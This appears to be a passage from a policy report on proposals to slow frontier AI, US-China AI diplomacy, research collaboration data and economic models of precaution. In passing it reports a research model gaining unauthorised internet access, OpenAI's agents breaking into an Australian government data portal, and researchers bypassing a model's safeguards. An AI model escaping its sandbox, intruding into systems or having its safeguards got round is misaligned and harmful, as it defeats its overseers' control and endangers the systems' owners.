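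Staying ahead of China was also an open aim of the essay, so Chinese readers could see that motive plainly. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. The Indian Express reported that he wanted stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorized distillation, in addition to the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment.

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asked the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It places his essay in the part of Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader does best to pause while the follower keeps racing. In that case, the follower stops only if it fears catastrophe more, so sharing evidence of danger with Beijing might do more than denying it chips. By the newspaper's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

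According to the same article, the third level, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, would probably be impossible to verify. Amodei cited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, as a precedent. Satellites could count missiles, but the pace of self-improvement has no such outward sign, and Amodei conceded that companies could find ways around limits on inputs such as chips.

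### How industry, Washington and Beijing answered

Within two days, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the plan. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk's support was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Foreign governments would then have to guess what the companies were building.

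Some Americans distrusted Anthropic as an advocate of restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing could produce the worst outcomes but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Like the Fudan researchers, Karpf pointed to Anthropic's upcoming share sale, and added that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Trump said no within three days, calling the fear of AI a "hoax". He also said, as quoted by Alberto, that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Both men objected that the United States would lose, and neither argued that slowing down would damage relations with China.

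Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered on September 14, calling for open and inclusive development of AI and warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern it. In the remarks the Global Times reported, he did not reject slowing down as such, and his wording was general enough to apply to chip controls, warnings about Chinese AI, or American talk of a race.

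The analysts the newspaper interviewed were more direct. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown proposal a story investors told to protect their interests and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge spending had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others, and warned that this thinking was splitting the global supply chain.

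The article's main argument makes it weak evidence that restraint breeds distrust. The analysts condemned both the call to slow down and the refusal to slow down as part of one effort to contain China. They treated Johnson and Bessent, who opposed a moratorium, no better than Amodei. If both policies draw the same accusation, the distrust probably comes from the rivalry with China behind both.

### An incident channel without a slowdown

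On September 20, a week after the essay, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. China's Commerce Ministry later confirmed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻 in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

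Two days after Bessent's proposal, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Xi arrived in Washington that week. *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he called on the United States and China to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

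The leaders nevertheless agreed to hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by November, and to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both commitments from a White House fact sheet, which used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the outcome similarly but kept the word "AI". The leaders also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

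Trump then ruled out slowing down, telling reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was not looking to "open it up". He also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead. If he meant the Chinese, each country suspected that month that the other's talk of restraint was a trick. Beijing spoke more warmly of the dialogue, and by September 28 was calling it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

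The two governments had therefore agreed to exchange safety information while the American president refused to slow down or share technology. Their small diplomatic agreement might lead to more sharing of safety information, but it did nothing for the other two kinds of collaboration, joint research and trade in chips.

A channel is useful only if people know when to use it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would run the channel on each side. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a more dangerous case. If American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government data portal, it was unclear how Washington would convince Beijing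 that it had not ordered an attack.

### Shenzhen, and a dialogue with no reported result

Before the leaders met again, Bessent set out broader aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Such an exchange of safety information would be much closer than a hotline to what a conditional pause would need.

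The chip dispute worsened first. By November 16 the United States had signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the agreement that day, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). The same day, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was therefore leading the safety talks while his department tightened chip controls.

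Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 anyway, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described them hugging briefly and holding hands. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

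The next day Bessent announced on television that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz pointed out that the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Bessent did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding covers more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but its only public basis is one side's description.

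The formal dialogue was due a week later. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both governments had confirmed it for November 27 and had been preparing the agenda within their trade talks. On November 24, the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网) still described it as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), where the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

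As of December 5, there appears to be no public account of the planned second session or its results. Officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting. Until one of the governments describes it, only the September session can be counted as completed.

### The companies' own pauses

While the governments talked, two American companies slowed some of their work on their own. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would suspend some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and wrote that its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

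Trump and Xi held their Washington summit during the second pause, so a halt at a leading American laboratory did not stop the two governments from reaching an agreement. This is weak evidence that unilateral pauses are safe, because the halt was a response to a security failure and lasted 11 days, too short a time for any rival to gain much from it.

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would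 postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, slow the frontier, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing toward superintelligence in the hope of setting an example on safety, and that its example led others to race as well. The Chinese government could reasonably make the same complaint about a company that delays one training run but stays in the lead.

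These pauses barely test whether rivals exploit restraint, because a rival would have had to notice the halt, change its plans and gain ground within a few weeks. The pauses do show that a company can stop briefly even if there is no treaty and its competitors continue.

### The lawsuit over a common slowdown

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

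On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The plaintiffs thought the companies had agreed to slow down, while Ma Jihua, one of the Chinese analysts, had responded to the same statements by telling the Global Times that no company would.

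The suit matters for international agreement because the second part of Amodei's plan was supposed to prepare for the third. If American companies cannot lawfully agree on a common pace, they cannot propose one to Chinese companies. Embedded evaluators avoid this legal problem because each company can admit them on its own. Governments could also remove the problem by setting the limits in law. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, encouraged outside checks but did not require a slower pace.

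### Reactions to slowing and reactions to chip controls

Amodei's essay combined pacing with export controls, but some other events that autumn involved only one of the two, which makes it a little easier to distinguish reactions to pacing from reactions to export controls.

| Event | Slowing or denial? | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, September | Both | The ministry warned against fear-mongering; analysts alleged containment |
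| Bessent's proposal for incident alerts, September | Neither | China agreed to a channel within a week |
| Supply-chain agreement with nine countries, November | Exclusion from trade | The ministry objected to closed circles |
| Limits on remote access to chips, November | Denial | Two ministries objected, and one threatened countermeasures |
| Slower work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, by December | Slowing, though Amodei still wanted controls | Senior advisers declined to follow but saw room for safety cooperation |

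Chip controls drew a stronger official response from China than proposals to slow down. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the new rules a violation of the leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures. By one estimate in the article, Chinese companies would have rented nearly a third of their advanced computing power from overseas data centers by the end of 2027. No Chinese ministry is known to have made a threat over a proposal to slow down, and it would have had little reason to, since a company's delay takes nothing away from China.

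Even so, China held back, and on November 24 it extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, who in September had complained of American zero-sum thinking, now said that Beijing was having "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Chip controls caused a dispute but did not end the talks, at least in the first weeks. They may still undermine cooperation, as predicted, if Washington enforces the rules strictly.

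None of this shows that China would slow down if the United States dropped its chip controls. China has its own reasons to continue, including the economic growth it expects from AI, and nobody has yet offered it a slowdown without chip controls.

### Why the talks advanced anyway

Cooperation on incidents moved forward in the same weeks that Washington ruled out slowing down. Opponents of a pause can argue that the refusal helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve the talks, much as Anthropic's policy paper had predicted for a country far ahead. A pause that erased the lead might therefore have ended his willingness to talk. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva meeting led to no second round, so a lead alone is not enough to keep talks going.

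Supporters of restraint can argue that fear of accidents encouraged cooperation. The only new mechanism was a channel for incidents, which Bessent proposed soon after the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done. The companies' warnings may have made officials take the danger more seriously, even those who rejected the companies' remedy. Fear of accidents fits the timing of the incident channel better than that of the dialogue, which the two governments had already agreed to in May.

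It is also possible that AI had little to do with it. The same two officials ran the AI dialogue and the trade talks, and both governments wanted to preserve a truce on tariffs. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to keep relations with Washington calm. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for the summit, suggested that the leaders would start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. An incident channel is similarly easy, because neither country has to give up any chips or training time.

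All these explanations fit the record, and more than one may be true. Amodei's proposal did not wreck relations between the governments, which reached an agreement within two weeks of it. The events also show that countries can exchange warnings without slowing down first. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If it lapses and officials keep using the channel, the explanation based on trade will look weaker.

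### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain, which thought the Paris statement did not address security enough, is now preparing its own text. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

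The main principle should be easy for governments to accept. Xi used nearly the same words in Washington and Shenzhen, and Bessent attributed a military version of them to both presidents. The parts on disclosure and independent checks would require more of governments, because they would extend the American and Chinese incident channel to other countries and put something like Amodei's evaluators into an international text. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, so Britain may have to keep those parts voluntary. A government could accept all four parts without delaying any training run. That may attract countries that refuse to slow down, but any limit on self-improving AI would have to be negotiated later.

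## What the data show about research ties between countries

Joint research is better documented than diplomacy because scientific papers list their authors' institutions. Counts of joint papers suggest that American and Chinese researchers have worked together less since about 2019. The government measures behind this decline were security screening (checking researchers for risky foreign links) and technology denial. The counts are much weaker evidence about the effects of a pause, because neither government slowed its own AI research.

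### Counting joint papers

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reported that China was also the strongest AI research partner of Britain and the European Union, in figures up to 2024.

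The number of joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but growth had almost stopped by the end of that period. Sources disagree on whether the number rose or fell in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a Stanford report that found a rise of 2.1 percent, the smallest since 2010. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown, found a rise of about 3 percent. Feng, in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, cites an earlier Stanford report that showed a fall from more than 10,000 papers to about 9,660. Differences this small probably depend on what each database counts as an AI paper.

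Later data show a decline in collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation", with one cluster of researchers around China and another around the United States. Partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), which includes an interview with Marina Zhang about the study. In machine learning, the share of papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links the fall to fewer papers coauthored by American and Chinese researchers.

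AI followed a broader pattern. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian defense think tank ASPI, covers more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies and also finds that collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. The share of China's international collaborations that included American scientists has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now.

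### Growth at home or politics?

Part of the decline comes from growth in total output rather than from less collaboration. Suppose two countries each publish 100 papers a year, 20 of them jointly. If one country's output triples and the number of joint papers stays at 20, their share of its output falls from 20 percent to less than 7 percent.

In 2000 the United States produced over five times as many AI papers as China. By 2025 China produced 35.91 percent of the world's AI papers and the United States 12.01 percent, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Because China's output has grown faster, the two countries' collaboration rates can move in opposite directions. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 AI papers published up to 2021, found that Americans were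 increasingly likely to work with Chinese colleagues, while China's rate of working with Americans had slipped since 2017.

ASPI tries to correct for growth by dividing the number of joint papers between two countries by the geometric mean of their outputs, which is the square root of the two outputs multiplied together. In the example above, that measure would still fall by 42 percent, so the correction removes only part of the effect.

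*The Securitization of Science* (2026) argues that growth inside China, more than policy, explains the country's falling share of international papers. Between 2018 and 2022, that share fell in all 20 fields examined, whether or not governments considered them sensitive. It fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but by only 2.7 in engineering, which has far more military uses. Caroline Wagner, who studies scientific collaboration at Ohio State University, also doubted that politics was the main cause in AI and told the South China Morning Post that no formal bans on collaboration existed.

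But growth in China's domestic research should have weakened its ties with Europe about as much as its ties with the United States. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found a larger drop with the United States, starting in 2019, before the pandemic. Domestic growth also cannot explain ASPI's finding that the volume of joint work has fallen since 2019. Some of that fall may come from fewer scientists holding posts in both countries, rather than from less collaboration, because a scientist with two posts can make a paper count as international without any foreign colleague.

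Since 2023, AI itself may also have reduced collaboration between countries. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined 76,338 papers in the journal PLOS ONE by authors whose first language was not English. In 2025 the odds that such a paper had an English-speaking co-author were 36 percent lower than in 2019. Researchers who can polish their English with a chatbot may have less need for a colleague to do it. If so, there would have been fewer joint papers even without political tension.

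### Investigations of scientists with Chinese ties

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage. Many of its cases were against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties in applications for federal grants. The department ended the program in 2022. Because the program threatened some scientists much more than others, researchers can compare the groups to look for cause and effect.

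Jia, Roberts and colleagues, in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, followed more than 102,000 American life scientists from 2015 to 2020. They compared scientists who had previously co-authored papers with colleagues in China to those who had done so with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with co-authors in China became less productive relative to the other group, and the gap was wider when the quality of their papers was taken into account. Jia and colleagues later extended the data to 2021 and over 113,000 scientists and again found a decline. It was sharpest in fields that had relied most on National Institutes of Health funding and on work with China, as one would expect if the investigations were the cause.

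The comparison rules out anything that hurt all international science equally, but not the pandemic, which may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. It also measures the output of life scientists, so it is only indirect evidence about joint papers in AI.

A similar comparison inside China covers about 24,000 researchers who had depended on American co-authors and about 18,000 who had depended on European ones. The researchers with American ties lost an estimated 6 to 13 percent of their yearly citations relative to those with European ties. They also moved away from American co-authors and toward more basic research. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here, since Americans may have become less willing to cite Chinese work.

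Geng, Wu and Chen measured collaboration directly, using data on 29 innovative countries from 2016 to 2022. They found that the China Initiative significantly reduced collaboration between the United States and China, and also weakened China's ties with some other advanced economies. If the countries used for comparison also pulled back from China, the study understates how much US collaboration with China fell.

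Some of those countries had rules of their own. According to ASPI, Australia's main research council cut its funding for projects with partners in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. In these cases, government policy reduced joint projects directly, by cutting their funding.

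An experiment avoids the problem of other events happening at the same time. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except that a key partner worked in either China or Germany. Both groups supported the Chinese version less, and many moved from full approval to approval with conditions. The drop in support was similar across fields, which may help explain why China's international share fell in psychology as well as in engineering. But the participants judged proposals on paper, and people may respond differently to a colleague they know.

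The number of Chinese-origin scientists returning from the United States to China was already rising before 2018 and then rose faster, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Among 10,280 researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2025, Carnegie China found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 percent in 2022. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that the Carnegie study attributes the change to both better opportunities in China and American entry barriers. The United States now refuses visas to some Chinese researchers, and China can stop its citizens from leaving if they break export rules in ways that threaten national security.

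### A conference rule that lasted four days

On March 23, 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS, the conference in that study, published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The rule shut out Huawei, SenseTime and other Chinese companies. Within two days the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers, and by the end of the week China's largest association of scientists and engineers had announced a boycott, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.

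The organizers withdrew the rule after four days and apologized. They had meant to apply only a list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. Even after the withdrawal, the Chinese association refused to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when it assessed scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home. A professor at an American public university described similar caution about contact with Chinese colleagues, even though his research was public. These are a few people's accounts, and a count of Chinese submissions before and after March would be better evidence.

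### Limits on chips and on models

Broad American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, three years after joint research peaked, so they cannot have started the decline. They may have deepened it, but visa limits and research-security rules were in force at the same time.

Influential Chinese research did not visibly shrink either. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number might have risen further without the controls, and a much-cited paper may not need many chips. A fairer test would compare Chinese groups that depended on the restricted chips with groups that needed few, before and after October 2022, and check whether the chip-dependent groups also lost foreign co-authors.

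An order that Anthropic received from the US government on June 12, 2026, went beyond chips and restricted access to the models themselves. It covered Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

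The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again.

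The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter and promised officials earlier access to future models, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, too short to show up in counts of papers. The order treated a British or Japanese scientist the same as a Chinese one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the American members of a research team could have kept using the model while their foreign colleagues lost access. The order did not require Anthropic to train its next model more slowly.

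### Research that companies do not publish

Counts of joint papers are a poor measure of collaboration on frontier AI, because companies build most of it and publish less and less about how they do it. Stanford HAI reports that companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities made one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. The number of joint papers by university researchers could therefore keep rising while companies share less about their most capable systems.

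### What the evidence implies for a pause

None of these studies includes a case of a country holding back its own work. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 are too recent to have affected the counts, because research can take a year or more to be published.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that research ties suffer when a government or institution treats one country's scientists as suspect. Rules that do this can also harm ties with people they do not cover. A unilateral pause need not have this effect, because a country can stop its own training runs without treating foreign scientists as suspect. The objection that researchers would leave for countries without a pause is untested, and if those who left kept co-writing papers with former colleagues, the number of international papers could even rise.

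Enforcing a coordinated pause could bring back the same suspicion, for example through the interviews with researchers that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. Scientists who remember the China Initiative might avoid foreign colleagues, especially if investigators questioned some nationalities more than others. Applying the same checks to everyone who trains large models would reduce that risk. Countries outside the treaty would still lose access to chips, and their scientists might react as Chinese scientists did to the NeurIPS rule.

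If governments agree to a pause, researchers could count joint papers before and after it begins, both in areas of AI that need large training runs and in areas that don't. If joint papers fell only in the areas that need large runs, that would suggest the pause had just stopped the work it was meant to stop. If they fell in both, and fell more between countries inside the pause and countries outside it, that would be much better evidence that restraint had discouraged international collaboration.

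## Economic and legal theory on putting protection or innovation first

A regulator can make a mistake by blocking a new technology that would have done good or by allowing one that does harm. When the evidence is imperfect, a stricter regulator will allow less harm but also block more good. Someone choosing between precaution and permissionless innovation is partly choosing which mistake to risk more often.

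### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company has built an AI system that will bring society a gain G with probability 1 − p or a loss L with probability p. The government can allow it now or make the company wait for tests. Waiting costs c, including the delayed benefits, and the tests reveal whether the system would bring the gain or the loss. Allowing it now is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Waiting is worth (1 − p)G − c on average, because the government would then allow the system only if the tests showed a gain. Waiting is therefore better when c is less than pL.

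With p = 0.1 and L = 60, the limit is 6. If G is 10, immediate release is worth 3 and waiting is worth 9 − c. The limit does not depend on G, although each month of delay sacrifices more when G is larger.

The limit changes a great deal with other assumptions, even if p and L stay the same.

| Assumption | Most that waiting should cost |
|---|---|
| The loss is permanent and waiting always reveals it | 6 |
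| Waiting reveals a harmful system only half the time | 3 |
| A foreign rival has an even chance of releasing the same system anyway, and the loss would reach everyone | 3 |
| People can undo 90 percent of the loss after release | 0.6 |
| People can undo 90 percent, and waiting reveals harm half the time | 0.3 |

Two people who agree on the chance and size of the harm can therefore differ twentyfold on how much delay to accept. Much of the dispute between protection and innovation is about whether society can reverse a mistake and whether people learn anything by waiting. A company can switch off a misbehaving model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei, for example, objected to a pause in 2023 because he thought people would have learned too little from it.

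The row about a foreign rival connects this dispute to the one over collaboration. If other countries will release the system anyway, a country that waits still bears the losses from delay but avoids less of the harm. An agreement to wait together would restore the limit to 6, and sharing test results could reduce the losses from waiting.

### When the two principles are compatible

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. The best-known weak version of precaution, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government can therefore count the harm it might allow, as this version requires, and also count the benefits it might block, as the weak innovation principle requires.

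The strong forms conflict because their supporters treat one of the errors as so bad that nothing could make up for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong precaution is paralyzing, since both regulating and doing nothing carry risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which makes a legal case for regulating AI, treats this as a serious challenge and discusses what role cost-benefit analysis should then have. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, critics say the paralysis is worst when senior officials use the principle for yes-or-no decisions.

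Precaution can also create new hazards. When governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes. Some proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Kaivanto would count such side effects among the drawbacks of intervening.

Kaivanto's own model comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy measurement indicates something real. Suppose a test gives each AI system a danger score. The regulator should block a system if its score is sufficiently more likely to come from a harmful system than from a harmless one. The required ratio is

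((1 − p)/p) × (G/L).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 9 × 10/60 = 1.5. If the test is useless, every score is equally likely from either kind of system, so the ratio is always 1, which is below the threshold, and the regulator should allow everything. Someone who thinks the loss would be 120 instead of 60 has a threshold of 0.75 and would block everything. If harmful systems instead score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones, these two people would disagree about only 8 percent of systems. Kaivanto expects opinion to polarize as in the first case when people stop trusting science, because they then treat every test as useless.

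In the middle range between blocking everything and allowing everything, the regulator should watch for more evidence. Kaivanto uses this range to explain regulatory sandboxes, which let a company try a product on a limited scale under supervision. The limits reduce the possible loss while the regulator learns. This works for an AI tool with a known purpose, such as reading medical scans. Kaivanto thinks it does not work for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses or estimate the loss from each error. This gap is considerable because the dispute over slowing down is about general-purpose models. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will dispute the size of the losses, so Kaivanto's model can help organize their disagreement but does not settle it.

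### Adopting slowly in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, after which some industries would be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and society learns this at the same speed regardless of how many industries have switched.

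If both technologies suit an industry equally well, it should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from the new technology, where Q_N and Q_O are the output levels of the new and old technologies. On the right, μλ is the current yearly chance of disaster, and η is the chance that the industry would be trapped. The bracket is what a trapped industry would lose, which is its old output plus the damage (δ times new output) minus the new output it still produces. g_N and g_O are the new and old growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

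Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, an expected wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50 percent chance that an industry gets trapped. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

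Faster growth can justify slower adoption because it also makes a disaster worse, and a society growing quickly loses little by waiting. The effect takes time to appear. With these numbers, the first industries should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. By year 40, about 30 percent of industries should be using the faster-growing technology, compared with 78 percent for the slower. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

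Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so these dates are not forecasts. Part of the delay, for example, comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally productive. If the slower-growing one began 10 percent ahead of the old technology, the first industries should switch after about 10 years instead of 18.

The model also supports regulation, since companies bear only part of the damage they cause and therefore adopt the technology too early. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the industry that should wait longest might adopt it first. A tax that differed by industry could correct this if the government knew how much damage each industry would do. With less information, the government could keep the technology out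 of the most dangerous industries for a time and let the others use it.

The model supports limits on use more strongly than a pause in development. In the model, the technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody adopts it, so society can wait and still have a better product later. A halt to training would slow or stop that improvement.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, often gets the opposite result by assuming that people discover harm only by using AI and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 but may also do damage of 4. Without learning, a government should adopt AI only if the chance of damage is below 25 percent. If a full trial in the first period would reveal the damage, the government could then withdraw AI, and the second period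 counts for 90 percent of the first, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, the government accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

The results depend on whether the government can reverse adoption, as in the worked example. They also depend on whether the government is optimistic, meaning that it expects more benefit than damage before it learns anything. The table compares first-period adoption with the level the government would choose if it could learn nothing.

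| Situation | People learn only through use | Time and testing reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is permanent, government optimistic | Slower | Slower |
| Adoption is permanent, government pessimistic | Faster, unless very pessimistic | No change |

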